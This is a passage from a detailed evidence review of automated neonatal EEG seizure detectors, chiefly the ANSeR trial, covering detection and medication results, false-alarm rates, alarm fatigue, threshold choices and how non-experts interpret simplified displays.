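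Pavel and colleagues suggest that ANSeR made no difference here because all eight hospitals were experienced in EEG monitoring. That is plausible, since staff without the software already identified almost nine in ten of the babies with seizures and had little room to improve. It doesn't explain why the results tended to be worse with the software, although chance could.

According to its registry record, copied in trials.co's *A Multicentre Clinical Investigation of a Decision Support Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure*, the trial aimed for sensitivity to be at least 25% higher with ANSeR and specificity no more than 10% lower. The record does not specify whether these goals apply to babies or hours. If the specificity goal applies to babies, the trial did not meet it, because the interval for the change in specificity extends to a loss of 14.1 points.

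The sensitivity figures also slightly overstate how well staff recognised seizures. Three of the babies counted as identified had no seizure hour that staff correctly recognised, because staff had marked the form or given a drug at some other time. One was in the ANSeR group and two were in the other group. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivities to 78% and 84% respectively.

### Which hours contained seizures

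ANSeR did much better on the trial's other main measure, the share of seizure hours that staff recognised.

| | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seizure hours | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
| Weekdays | 125 of 197 (63.5%) | 155 of 331 (46.8%) | 16.6 (0.1 to 32.3) |
| Weekends | 52 of 71 (73.2%) | 22 of 60 (36.7%) | 36.6 (4.4 to 64.3) |
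| Day shifts | 91 of 128 (71.1%) | 92 of 191 (48.2%) | 22.9 (3.2 to 41.2) |
| Night shifts | 86 of 140 (61.4%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 18.9 (1.1 to 35.9) |

By coincidence, staff recognised 177 seizure hours in each group. The percentages differ because the group without ANSeR had 123 more seizure hours in total. Staff missed 214 hours in that group, compared with 91 in the ANSeR group.

It is less clear why the totals differed. The group without ANSeR happened to include six more babies with seizures, and its babies with seizures averaged 10.3 seizure hours each, compared with 8.4 in the ANSeR group. ANSeR may have led to earlier treatment, which shortened the seizures. The median seizure burden was lower with ANSeR, at 32 minutes against 47, but that difference could easily be chance. Alternatively, a few babies with many hours of hard-to-recognise seizures may have ended up in the group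 without the software. Every hour counted equally, so a baby with 40 seizure hours had 40 times as much influence on the result as a baby with one.

The researchers allowed for this by bootstrapping. A computer drew babies at random from each group at each hospital, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appeared several times and others not at all. It then recalculated the percentages and repeated the process 100,000 times. If a few babies had produced most of the effect, the results would have varied widely from one repetition to the next.

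They varied a lot, which is why the interval runs from 3.6 to 37.1 points. At the recognition rate of the group without ANSeR, staff would have recognised about 121 of the ANSeR group's 268 seizure hours. They recognised 56 more than that, and the interval is compatible with a true gain of 10 to 99 hours. ANSeR therefore probably helped staff recognise seizure hours in these hospitals, but the benefit could be too small to matter or larger than the 25 points the researchers had hoped for.

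Staff marked 247 hours on the forms with ANSeR and 214 without it, and a similar share of the marks were wrong (39% and 37%). The improvement therefore did not come from marking hours indiscriminately. Staff made about one false mark per 70 hours of monitoring with ANSeR and one per 89 hours without it.

The trial had five primary outcomes, three measured per baby and two per hour, and only the share of seizure hours recognised differed clearly between the groups. Pavel and colleagues consider this result important because babies with a high seizure burden tend to do worse. That association is a reason to test whether better recognition improves babies' outcomes, which this trial did not do.

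### The weekend result

The difference between the groups was more than twice as large at weekends as on weekdays. Pavel and colleagues suggest that fewer EEG experts work at weekends, so staff need the software more. They see the weekend result as a hint of what might happen in hospitals with no EEG expert.

The evidence for this result is modest. The researchers chose to compare weekdays with weekends after the trial, and the weekend hours came from only 13 babies with ANSeR and 10 without. A test of whether the benefit differed between weekdays and weekends gave p = 0.038, but this was one of two comparisons chosen after the trial. The other, between day and night shifts, showed no such difference, although expert help is often hard to get at night too.

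A shortage of experts also explains only about half of the pattern. The gap between the groups was 20 points wider at weekends than on weekdays. About 10 of those points came from staff without ANSeR doing worse at weekends, as expected with fewer experts. The other 10 came from staff with ANSeR doing better at weekends, and it is hard to see how having fewer experts would cause that. With so few babies, chance may explain much of the pattern.

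### The babies whom staff missed

Staff missed ten babies with seizures, six with ANSeR and four without. All six in the ANSeR group and three of the other four had seizures totalling 40 minutes or less. Kharoshankaya and colleagues found more bad outcomes above that level, so most of the missed babies were probably not at the highest risk from the seizures themselves, though the cause could still be serious.

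The alarm never sounded for two of the six babies in the ANSeR group. Both had moderate HIE and a suppressed background EEG, and their seizures were weak and confined to the centre of the head. Detectors tend to miss such seizures on recorded EEG. The alarm apparently sounded for the other four, but staff neither marked the form nor gave a drug. Pavel and colleagues think those seizures were too short to be noticed. In a seventh baby, ANSeR detected seizures, but staff did not recognise them in any of the hours in which they occurred.

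The full EEG was on the screen for all of these babies, and the staff had been trained to read it, but this backup did not help the two babies for whom ANSeR gave no alarm. A unit where nobody can read the EEG would not have this backup.

### Did the software lead to unneeded drugs?

Pavel and colleagues conclude that ANSeR is "safe" and did not lead to unnecessary medication. They counted a dose as inappropriate if there was no confirmed seizure in the hour when staff gave it or the hour before. Among babies with seizures, 12 of 32 received at least one inappropriate dose with ANSeR, compared with 12 of 38 without it. The rate was 5.9 percentage points higher with ANSeR, with an interval from −14.0 to 26.3. This is the only medication result in the paper's abstract.

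Results from babies without seizures are a better test of whether false alarms lead to unneeded treatment. Among these babies, 10 of 96 (10.4%) received an inappropriate dose with ANSeR, compared with 4 of 92 (4.3%) without it, a difference of 6.1 percentage points (confidence interval −0.3 to 13.5).

This interval only just includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, as Pavel and colleagues say, but ANSeR may still have caused extra medication. The best estimate is one extra medicated baby for every 16 without seizures, and the data are compatible with anything from no increase to one extra in every seven. The trial would have failed a non-inferiority test even if the test had allowed an increase of 10 percentage points.

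The extra babies wrongly flagged in the ANSeR group all seem to have received drugs. Any therapeutic dose counted as a flag, so the 15 babies without seizures whom staff flagged in that group probably include the ten who received drugs. That leaves about five whom staff marked on the form but did not treat, compared with six in the other group.

There are other possible explanations. By chance, the ANSeR group included more babies with severe HIE (21, against 11), and doctors may be quicker to medicate very sick babies. Some "inappropriate" doses may also have been for real seizures that lasted less than 30 seconds. Counting doses instead of babies brings the groups closer, with 26 inappropriate doses in the ANSeR group and 21 in the other. The paper does not report how many of these doses followed an alarm, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the software led to them.

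Pavel and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant increase in medication to their cautious threshold. Even if their conclusion is correct, it may not hold for a detector with a lower threshold, which would sound more often. The trial's outcomes also did not include deaths or the babies' later development, so "safe" covers only a narrow range of harms.

Several of the researchers had helped to develop ANSeR, and Pavel and colleagues declare an issued patent relating to EEG signals. Nihon Kohden, which made the monitors connected to ANSeR, was one of three funders but had no role in the design or analysis. The paper reports the unfavourable medication figures in full, so these interests do not make the data less reliable, but they are a reason to rely on those figures more than on the word "safe".

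### An earlier pilot with fewer electrodes

A small earlier trial is in some ways more relevant to the many ordinary units that use only a few electrodes. In *A Pilot Study of Continuous Limited-Channel aEEG in Term Infants with Encephalopathy*, Lawrence, Mathur and colleagues (2009) monitored 40 infants at one hospital for 72 hours with aEEG and a detector called Recognize. Staff could see the aEEG and the detector's output for 20 of the infants, and neither for the other 20. When the detector flagged a possible seizure in the first group, staff checked the aEEG to decide whether it was real.

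The detector found 615 of 1,116 seizures (55%), and 87% of seizures longer than a minute, with a false alarm about every 11 hours. More than 90% of the seizures had no outward signs. Lawrence and colleagues report that doctors could accurately tell real seizures from false alarms. But Pavel and colleagues report that staff in the pilot recognised seizures in only 12 of the 25 infants who had them, seven in the visible group and five in the hidden group.

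In the pilot, seizure burden was 52% lower in the group whose staff could see the aEEG and the seizure detector than in the group where both were hidden. If the monitoring had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 11% of the time (P = .114). The larger trial by Hunt and colleagues, which also hid an aEEG monitor from staff in one group, found no reduction in seizure time. The pilot also cannot show how much the detector contributed, because staff who saw it also saw the aEEG.

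Its most useful result for a unit with simple equipment is that the aEEG missed 24% of seizures because the few electrodes were in the wrong places. Conventional EEG, also recorded for 12 hours in 34 of the infants, showed 426 seizures, and 103 of them did not appear on the aEEG. If the detector found 55% of the remaining 76%, the electrodes and software together would catch only about 42% of all seizures. This estimate is rough because the 55% and 76% come from different sets of seizures.

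### Would the results be the same without EEG readers?

Pavel and colleagues expect ANSeR to be more useful in hospitals with less EEG experience. There are many such hospitals, since only a few highly specialised centres can monitor EEG for 24 to 48 hours or longer (*Neonatal status epilepticus*). Staff who recognise few seizures, like those in the study by Murray and colleagues, have more room to improve.

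Not all the trial's hospitals usually read full EEG as it was recorded. According to Onderzoek met Mensen, standard care at the Dutch centre was aEEG with at most two channels, and specialists read the full EEG afterwards. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from doctors who usually relied on a simpler display, which makes it more likely that similar doctors would benefit too.

However, the trial tested ANSeR together with an EEG that staff could check. When the alarm sounded, a doctor could look at the trace and dismiss the alarm if it came from the baby's breathing. This may have prevented many unneeded doses. When Mathieson and colleagues tested ANSeR on recorded EEG, at the same threshold and with recordings about as long as those in the trial, it raised a false alarm in at least 19 of 35 seizure-free babies (54%). In the trial, staff flagged only 16% of the babies without seizures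 and gave drugs to 10%.

If false alarms were about as common in the trial as on the recordings, staff must have dismissed or ignored most of them. Pavel and colleagues did not report how many alarms sounded, so comparing the two studies cannot prove this. If it is true, a unit that treated every alarm as a seizure could give drugs to about five times as many seizure-free babies as the trial hospitals did. A nurse who cannot read the EEG would need another way to tell which alarms are false.

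The trial hospitals also had trained staff to apply the nine electrodes and maintain recording quality, and all their clinical teams received training in aEEG, full EEG and ANSeR. A small hospital might have more loose electrodes and less practice at recognising their effects, which would mean more false alarms.

The trial supports giving a detector to staff who can check its output, mainly to help them recognise more of the hours in which seizures occur. It is much weaker evidence for giving a coloured light to staff who cannot check it. Those staff could benefit more than staff at the trial hospitals did, because they recognise fewer seizures without help, but they could also give more unneeded drugs, and the trial does not show which effect would be larger.

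### Trials since ANSeR

trials.co's *The Effect of AI-assisted cEEG Diagnosis on the Administration of Antiseizure Medication* gives the registered design of the most relevant later trial, which is in China. Neonatologists read full EEG with or without a detector, a gradient-boosted model that combines many simple decision rules and is not deep learning. The main outcome is the share of babies who receive an anti-seizure drug before any seizure appears on the EEG, or without ever having one. The researchers also planned to measure deaths and development at six months. The trial could answer the medication question that ANSeR left open, although the neonatologists can still see the EEG.

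The trial's size is uncertain. The registry record gives a planned size of 1,000 babies, but *Evaluation of the clinical effect of an artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and treatment* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 370 in six units, apparently part of the same project. If drugs went to seizure-free babies at the same rates as in the ANSeR trial, and the same share of babies had no seizures, a trial of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference between those rates, while one of 370 would have about a 50% chance.

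The randomised trial *The Effect of AI-assisted cEEG Diagnosis on the Administration of Antiseizure Medication* was due to finish in March 2024, but no results appear to have been published. In June 2026, its registry entry still listed its status as unknown and had not been updated since April 2023. The same hospital withdrew a related observational study, *AI-assisted cEEG Diagnosis of Neonatal Seizures in Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, before enrolling anyone. Its stated reason was that "the other study" had finished collecting data as planned. If that means the randomised trial, the results may exist but remain unpublished.

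Other recent studies test the equipment or software without letting staff act on the output. *Electroencephalography in the Neonate* (2023), a Brisbane study listed in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR), is comparing a detector with two neurologists. It runs the detector first on a commercial EEG machine and then on a wireless one the size of a credit card. Clinicians cannot see the EEG. By February 2025, the study had recruited four of a planned 40 babies.

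ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Newborn Brain Test (NBT)* describes a study in Cork that used Cergenx's Wave monitor to make 15-minute recordings of 93 babies. This study also withheld the algorithm's output from staff so that it would not affect the babies' care, so it cannot show how a nurse would use the result. MedPath's *Newborn Brain Test (NBT)* mentions plans for a larger investigation.

Two other projects aim to make monitoring easier, but neither is a randomised trial of a detector. An observational study in Nantes, listed in Decentrialz's *Critical Care Optimized Pediatric and Neonatal Quantitative Neuromonitoring*, was recruiting 120 children under two in March 2026 to develop and test a bedside display. Imperial College London's *Brain monitoring cap for newborns promises more effective detection of brain seizures* describes an EEG cap that staff without specialist training can fit in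 under five minutes. The three-year project will add early AI tools for seizure detection and try the cap in a newborn unit.

ANSeR's developers now promote it with more confidence than their trial supports. Their research centre, the INFANT Centre in Cork, says in *From research to real-time care* that it designed ANSeR to act as an "EEG expert at the cot side" around the clock, but reports no new trial. In the 2020 trial, staff who had both ANSeR and the full EEG still missed a third of the seizure hours.

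*Updated recommendations for the design of therapeutic trials for neonatal seizures* describes detectors as potentially valuable in drug trials, but still recommends having expert EEG readers available day and night.

The British trial *EAGLET*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, is designed to assign 140 newborns either to aEEG alone or to aEEG with neurophysiologists reviewing the full EEG during the recording. It will compare how well each approach diagnoses seizures and how quickly the babies receive treatment. The trial does not include a detector, but it could show how much diagnosis and treatment suffer when no expert reads the full EEG, which is the gap a detector would have to fill.

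## False alarms on the ward and how staff respond

Pavel and colleagues did not report alarm counts or response times from the ANSeR trial, but the false alarm rates that Mathieson and colleagues measured on recorded EEG give a rough idea of the workload. A rate of 0.04 per hour means about one false alarm a day for one baby. The table extends this estimate to a unit that monitors five babies at once. The last column assumes someone spends five minutes checking each alarm, which is a guess.

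| Threshold | False alarms per hour, one cot | Per day, one cot | Per day, five cots | Time to check them, five cots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 | 5 | 24 minutes |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 3 | 14 | 1.2 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 9 | 43 | 3.6 hours |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 29 | 144 | 12 hours |

A unit caring for a baby with a lot of breathing or pulse artefact could have many more false alarms than the table suggests, and alarms for real seizures would add to the total. The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the detector. With the three that Keene and colleagues compared, five cots would produce about 13, 26 or 435 false alarms a day, the last being about one every three minutes.

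Most hours of EEG monitoring contain no seizure. In the trial, 659 of 13,827 hours, about one in 21, contained one. If ANSeR had run the whole time at 0.04 false alarms per hour, it would have raised about 550 false alarms, slightly fewer than the number of seizure hours. At 0.36 per hour, it would have raised about 5,000, or seven to eight for every seizure hour. It ran for about half the time, so at the lower rate the trial hospitals probably had around 270 false alarms.

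The share of alarms that are false also differs greatly between babies. In the trial, 188 of the 258 babies had no confirmed seizures, so almost any alarm for them would have been false. At 0.36 false alarms per hour, each would have had about 19 over an average recording of 54 hours. A nurse looking after one of these babies could reasonably conclude that the detector is useless, even if most of its alarms for other babies on the unit are right.

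### Why the trial used a threshold of 0.5

On recorded EEG, ANSeR agreed best with the expert at a threshold of 0.4. The trial team chose 0.5 because they feared that frequent false alarms would make staff lose confidence in the software and silence it. The team also wanted every hospital to use the same setting, so staff could not adjust it for individual babies.

The fear is plausible, but a trial with only one threshold could not test it. Mathieson and colleagues' proposed limit of one false alarm every two hours was also an assumption. It would allow 60 false alarms a day across five cots.

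The cautious setting misses more seizures. If the median rates held for all the seizures and hours of EEG in the validation, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would detect about 460 more seizures and cause about 1,300 more false alarms, or nearly three extra false alarms for each extra seizure. This estimate is rough because it applies medians to totals. It also probably understates the ratio for an ordinary unit, which could be above four, because babies with seizures were overrepresented in the validation.

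Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how staff respond to the alarm. A doctor who checks the EEG loses a few minutes to a false alarm, but if staff respond by giving phenobarbital, a baby could receive a drug it doesn't need. For Persyst's newborn detector, Duckworth and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.4 when someone will review the EEG before acting, and 0.6 or higher when the output will guide drug treatment. They advise against going below 0.4 because too many false alerts could make staff respond less.

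Units with no one trained to read EEG could benefit most from a low detection threshold, but their staff are also the least able to tell which of the extra alarms are false.

A lower threshold is probably easiest to justify before anyone has found a baby's first seizure. Finding it can lead doctors to diagnose a stroke or an infection, whereas missing one more seizure in a baby already under treatment usually matters less. A unit could start with a low threshold and raise it once an expert has confirmed seizures. This would only make sense if staff kept tracking the baby's seizure burden in some other way, since they still need to know whether treatment is working.

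### Detectors in daily use

*Assessing the Feasibility of Providing a Real-Time Response to Seizures* (Sharpe, Davis and colleagues, 2019) describes how five newborn intensive care units tried to respond to seizures around the clock. The units had set up continuous video EEG for a trial of the anti-seizure drug levetiracetam. They used Persyst's detector, and technicians at the company Corticare also reviewed the EEG. By the time of the study, the units had monitored 260 babies for two to six days each. The researchers interviewed 25 people, including neurologists, neonatologists, study coordinators and Corticare technicians.

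The neurologists found the detector useful, but not accurate enough to use without an expert checking its output. Pavel and colleagues, who cite the study, add that staff reported a high rate of false detections. The technicians' reviews led to earlier detection and reassured families and neonatologists, but did not reduce the neurologists' workload. Units still struggled to attach electrodes, especially out of hours, and to provide specialists who could review suspected seizures as they happened. Sharpe and colleagues concluded that this level of care was not yet feasible in ordinary practice.

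These findings are opinions rather than counts of alarms, and some interviewees worked for the company that provided the technicians. The detector was also older than the Persyst versions that Keene, Duckworth and their colleagues tested, so newer versions may raise fewer false alarms. The neurologists' view is still useful evidence because they could compare the detector's output with the EEG.

Mathieson and colleagues cite the pilot trial by Lawrence and colleagues as evidence that trained staff can dismiss false alarms, because only one inappropriate drug dose followed 232 false detections. However, staff probably did not see all 232. That number fits the total for all 40 infants, whose 2,708 hours of monitoring at 0.09 false alarms per hour would give about 240, and staff could see the detector's output for only half of these infants. If the false alarms were evenly split, staff saw about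 116. They also had training and an aEEG trace to check each alarm against, so the result may not apply to staff who see only a coloured light.

### Alarm fatigue

The trial team's worry is familiar in intensive care, where monitors, ventilators and pumps all sound alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* defines alarm fatigue as the sensory overload and desensitisation that develop when clinicians hear too many alarms, and cites research in which 85–99% of intensive care alarms were false or clinically insignificant. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* reports that up to 80% of bedside monitor alarms in newborn units are false. The first figure is broader because it includes correct alarms that need no action. On a newborn unit, that could be an alarm for an oxygen level that dips for five seconds and recovers before anyone reaches the cot.

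Pulse oximeters measure blood oxygen and pulse rate through the skin. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from these devices in one Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Only about 3% of the alarms were for pulse rate, yet the median infant had 71 of those a day. That daily figure is uncertain because the study also gives an average of one pulse-rate alarm per hour, or about 24 a day. Even at the lower rate, nine false EEG alarms a day would add little to the total noise around a cot.

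The share of alarms that are false may matter more than the number of false alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites research in which nurses' fatigue increased as this share rose from 30% to 70%. By the same rough method as before, about 13% of ANSeR's alarms in the 70-infant validation would have been false at a threshold of 0.5, and nearly half at 0.3. Both shares would be higher on a unit where fewer babies have seizures.

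*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* gives some reason for concern about how nurses respond to alarms in general intensive care. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing, delaying, ignoring or switching off an alarm without investigating it counted as ineffective. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on managing alarms and to 46.9% afterwards, so more than half of their responses were still ineffective. The improvement may not all be due to the manual.

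An alarm can also seem resolved when nobody has found its cause. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes an earlier study in a newborn unit with private rooms. The researchers in that study judged monitoring to be safe because few alarms for low oxygen or slow heartbeat repeated. An alarm repeated only if the problem lasted more than 45 seconds and the nurse had not silenced or paused it. Silencing an alarm therefore counted as a response, whereas the general intensive care study counted silencing without investigating as a failure. A nurse can also silence an EEG alarm without knowing whether the baby had a seizure.

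All this research concerns other kinds of alarm, so the idea that staff would become desensitised to a seizure detector is an inference. They might not, because EEG alarms are rare enough to stand out. But a nurse can often check an oxygen alarm by looking at the baby and the probe, whereas most newborn seizures have no visible signs. Alarms for those seizures would look false from the cot side even when they were correct. Staff who cannot read the EEG may therefore lose confidence in a detector faster than its error rate justifies.

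### Ways to reduce false alarms

The simplest remedy is to delay the alarm until the problem has lasted a minimum time. A delay of just over 30 seconds would have removed 87% of the pulse oximeter alarms in the Kenyan unit. It would probably help much less with an EEG detector such as ANSeR, which already averages its scores over time, because breathing artefact can continue for many minutes. A longer delay would also suppress alarms for real seizures. In the validation by Mathieson and colleagues, the median seizure in a typical baby lasted 115 seconds, so a two-minute minimum would prevent alarms for more than half of that baby's seizures. Persyst's company page *Seizure Detection* describes a compromise in its adult detector. Users can set a minimum duration for each patient, and the trend still displays shorter detections. This only helps if someone looks at the trend and knows what to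 do about a short detection.

Another approach is to sound the alarm only when seizures reach a set burden. Ceribell's Clarity measures the burden over the previous five minutes, and Persyst has added notifications that let the user choose the threshold. By Ceribell's figures, limiting Clarity's alerts to almost continuous seizures would cut false alerts across five cots from about 24 a day to seven.

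Raising the alert level can leave more seizures unflagged than the fall in sensitivity suggests. When Anand and colleagues raised Clarity's alert level from 75 to 150 seconds of seizure in any five-minute period, sensitivity fell by only four percentage points, but the definition of a correct answer changed too. If a recording peaks at 100 seconds of seizure in five minutes, failing to flag it counts as an error at the 75-second level but as correct at the 150-second level.

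A burden alarm can also miss a baby who has frequent short seizures. Suppose a baby has a one-minute seizure every five minutes. Any five-minute period then contains 60 seconds of seizure, so an alarm set at 75 seconds never sounds, even if the detector makes no mistakes. At 12 minutes of seizure an hour, the baby would pass 40 minutes in under three and a half hours, a total that Kharoshankaya and colleagues associated with worse outcomes.

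A burden alarm may also sound in the hours when staff need it least. In the ANSeR trial, staff in both groups were more likely to recognise a seizure hour when it contained more seizure time. An alarm that sounds only when seizure burden is high will not sound during many of the hours that staff are most likely to miss. It is better suited to warning of an emergency than to finding a baby's first seizure.

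Since a few babies account for many of the false alarms, it makes sense to set the threshold separately for each baby. Mathieson and colleagues suggest making ANSeR less sensitive for a baby with a lot of artefact. Pavel and colleagues expect personalised settings to improve performance but did not test them.

False alarms can depend on the measurements used to set up a detector. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* tested a different kind of device, which looks for changes in heart rhythm. The researchers set each patient's threshold from the first 24 hours of recording, during which patients were supposed to complete three tasks. Four recordings produced 65 of the 90 false alarms. Two of those four patients had not completed the exercise bike task, which may have left their thresholds too low.

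Newborn units can't easily set aside a day for a detector to learn what is normal for each baby, because that day's recording would often include seizures. In the validation by Mathieson and colleagues, EEG recording typically began seven hours after birth, and the first seizure in babies who had any typically came at 19 hours. Staff could instead raise the threshold whenever a baby sets off many alarms, but frequent alarms can also mean frequent seizures, and only someone who can read the EEG can tell whether the alarms are false.

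Signal quality checks avoid some of this difficulty because they target faulty recordings directly. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* reports that neural networks combined with such checks cut false alarms for slow heartbeat in newborn units by about 36%, with a sensitivity of 99.2%. According to the review, no prospective study has shown that using AI to suppress alarms improves babies' health.

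Breathing is the main cause of ANSeR's false alarms. The *ANSeR educational support document*, a training guide for clinicians, explains that breathing rocks the baby's head slightly against the cot. This leaves a regular rhythm on the EEG. A signal check could detect a loose electrode, but this rhythm appears even when every electrode is working. One clue that breathing is the cause is that the rhythm moves to the other side of the EEG when staff turn the baby's head.

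The guide treats each detection as a prompt to review the EEG and provides a series of checks. A nurse without EEG training could do some of them, such as noticing that someone is patting the baby or using the machine's own test for a bad electrode contact. With practice, a nurse might also be able to use a ruler on the screen to check whether the waves line up with the baby's breathing or pulse. The final check, whether the rhythm evolves like a seizure, is much harder, especially since some real seizures barely evolve. If the answer is still unclear, the guide recommends asking someone else. The guide includes practice examples but no results on how accurately staff use the checks.

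Remote expert review could provide a second opinion. *Real-time detection of neonatal seizures improves with on demand EEG interpretation* describes a hospital where staff monitored babies with cEEG and aEEG together, and neonatologists could ask a neurologist to read the cEEG immediately. As the title indicates, real-time detection improved. *AI Based Detection of Seizure and Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus* describes a similar arrangement at a community hospital, though not for newborns. That hospital used urgent neurology review to limit the consequences of its automated detector's moderate false-positive rate.

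It is difficult to find enough experts to check the alarms. *Updated recommendations for the design of therapeutic trials for neonatal seizures* notes that many specialist hospitals cannot provide EEG monitoring for newborns day and night. A regional service could share EEG readers between hospitals, but false alarms would still limit how many babies each reader could cover. If each false alarm took five minutes to check, a reader covering 50 cots at 0.04 false alarms per cot per hour would have two to check each hour, or about ten minutes' work. At 0.36 per cot per hour, there would be 18 to check, or 90 minutes' work every hour. The service would then need either at least two readers on duty at all times or a higher alarm threshold, which would miss more seizures.

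## How clinicians without EEG training judge simplified outputs

When no expert is available to check an alarm, the baby's treatment depends on how the nurse or doctor at the cot interprets the display. A few research groups have asked people to judge newborn recordings simplified by compressing the trace, adding a detector's output or turning the EEG into sound. All the studies are small, and none tested a coloured light.

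### Reading a compressed trace

Rennie, Chorley and colleagues (2004), in *Non-expert use of the cerebral function monitor for neonatal seizure detection*, tested the oldest simplification, single-channel aEEG. Four neonatologists at King's College Hospital in London who had never read an aEEG each had three to five hours of individual training with 20 explained examples, which the researchers thought was more than most clinicians receive. Each doctor then judged one-hour traces from 19 babies with seizures and 21 traces without seizures. They had no time limit and could look back at the examples.

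At 6 cm of trace per hour, the speed most often used on wards, the doctors recognised an average of 38% of the traces with seizures. At 15 and 30 cm per hour they recognised 54% and 55%, but they also reported seizures more often in traces that had none. At least part of the improvement therefore came from reporting seizures more readily. Agreement between the doctors was poor at every speed (kappa 0.01 to 0.39).

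All four doctors recognised seizures in only four of the 19 babies, three of whom were visibly convulsing. The fourth baby was paralysed for ventilation and had strong seizures that met the definition of status epilepticus.

Rennie and colleagues believed that experts would also have struggled to see short, weak or local seizures on a single channel, so inexperience was probably not the only reason the non-experts had difficulty.

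A later study of experienced readers, *Inter-rater reliability of amplitude-integrated EEG for the detection of neonatal seizures* (2020), supports this. Five neonatologists familiar with aEEG read 24-hour recordings from 35 infants, seven of whom had a total of 169 seizures on full video EEG. Each neonatologist found between 18% and 38% of the seizures and missed 77–90% of the seizure time, because experience cannot restore information that the display leaves out. They nevertheless reported seizures in 10 to 15 infants, so each wrongly flagged at least three infants, and one wrongly flagged at least eight.

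### Adding a detector's output

The 2015 survey by Temko and colleagues tested whether a detector's output helps people who already have an aEEG. All three displays added to the aEEG helped the five neonatologists recognise recordings with seizures. They recognised 80% of these recordings with the yes/no line, 88% with the colour map and 92% with the probability trend.

The doctors also marked when each seizure started and stopped. By this measure, doctors using any of the visual displays were more accurate on these recordings than doctors using aEEG alone, but less accurate than the software alone. Temko and colleagues concluded that clinicians trust aEEG by default and would need time to gain confidence in the algorithm.

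The doctors trusted the software too little rather than too much, but this may not be reassuring. The software was unusually accurate on the chosen recordings, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, so more confidence in it would have helped. The same confidence would do harm if the software missed a baby's seizures. The survey included too few of the software's mistakes to show how doctors respond to them.

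Fourteen people took the survey, but the paper reports results on the visual displays from only the five neonatologists with EEG experience, whose opinions the researchers considered most valuable. The other nine may have been more like the staff who most need a simple display.

Nurses are largely missing from this research, although they spend the most time beside the monitor. *Nurses’ experiences and perspectives on aEEG monitoring in neonatal care* reports interviews with 20 nurses at a Dutch intensive care unit. One of the seven themes was the performance of the automated seizure detection software. Interviews can't measure how often nurses would act correctly on the software's output.

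### Turning the EEG into sound

The Cork group has also tried replacing the visual trace with sound. Newborn EEG is too low in frequency to hear, so software has to raise it into the audible range. The rhythm usually slows during a seizure, and people may notice a falling pitch more easily than a gradual change in the spacing of waves.

Gómez, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *On sound-based interpretation of neonatal EEG*, compared two ways of turning newborn EEG into sound. The first, a phase vocoder, raises every frequency in the EEG by the same factor and can change the playback speed separately. The other produces a single tone whose pitch follows the voltage and whose loudness follows the size of the waves, so a repeating wave sounds like a rhythm.

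Eleven people without EEG expertise judged ten short clips by reading the trace and ten more with each version of the sound. They first received three seizure and three non-seizure examples for each method. Half the clips in the pool were seizures and half were ordinary EEG, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the pool difficult by choosing each baby's weakest seizures lasting one to five minutes, and ordinary EEG that was strong or looked like a seizure, including breathing and pulse artefacts.

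Participants were right 69% of the time both with the trace and with the phase vocoder at real-time speed. With the sound sped up ten times, they were right 73% of the time with the phase vocoder and 76% with the tone. Each figure is based on 110 answers, so the gap between 69% and 76% is about eight answers and could easily be chance. Participants also used the methods one after another, so practice may have helped them with the later ones.

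The clearer difference was in the spread of scores, which was widest when participants read the trace. Three of the 11 scored below the average, and together they averaged more than 40 percentage points less than the other eight. Given the overall average of 69%, the three must have averaged about 40% or less, which is worse than guessing, and the eight about 80% or more. With sound, the same two groups were never more than 15 points apart.

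The comparison exaggerates the difference between the groups, because the researchers used the trace scores to form them and ten clips are too few to measure anyone's ability well. Still, it suggests that most people can learn something from a trace in a few minutes while a minority go badly wrong, and a hospital would not know which of its nurses were in that minority.

Gómez and colleagues also have a plausible explanation for why faster playback might help. In their clips, the main frequency of a seizure typically fell by 0.37 octaves per minute, for example from 6 Hz to 4.6 Hz, while ordinary EEG and artefacts showed no consistent change. When six volunteers judged whether the pitch of artificial tones was rising or falling, nearly all their mistakes came when it changed about as slowly as in the seizures, or more slowly. Playing the EEG ten times faster makes the pitch fall ten times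 as quickly, which is easy to hear.

This is the same survey that O'Sullivan and colleagues included in their paper on the traffic-light tablet.

### Letting the software set the speed

An hour of EEG still takes six minutes to play at ten times normal speed. Faster playback saves time but makes short seizures harder to catch. Gómez-Quintana and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a seizure detector to control the speed. The software plays stretches with a low seizure probability very fast and slows down where the probability is high. It also lowers the volume of the stretches that look least like seizures, and places channels to the listener's left or right according to electrode position. On average, an hour of EEG becomes five seconds of sound.

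Twenty-three clinicians listened to all 79 recordings in the Helsinki set without seeing the EEG, and answered whether each contained any seizure. They had trained on five example clips lasting less than a minute in total, three with seizures, one of normal EEG and one with a heartbeat artefact. The researchers compared the majority answer for each recording with the majority view of the three experts who had marked the EEG.

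The clinicians' majority judgment correctly identified 42 of the 47 infants with seizures (a sensitivity of 0.89) and 25 of the 32 without (a specificity of 0.78). A "yes" was right 86% of the time and a "no" 83% of the time. In a group like the European cohort, where about a third of monitored infants had seizures, a "yes" would be right about 66% of the time and a "no" about 94% at the same sensitivity and specificity.

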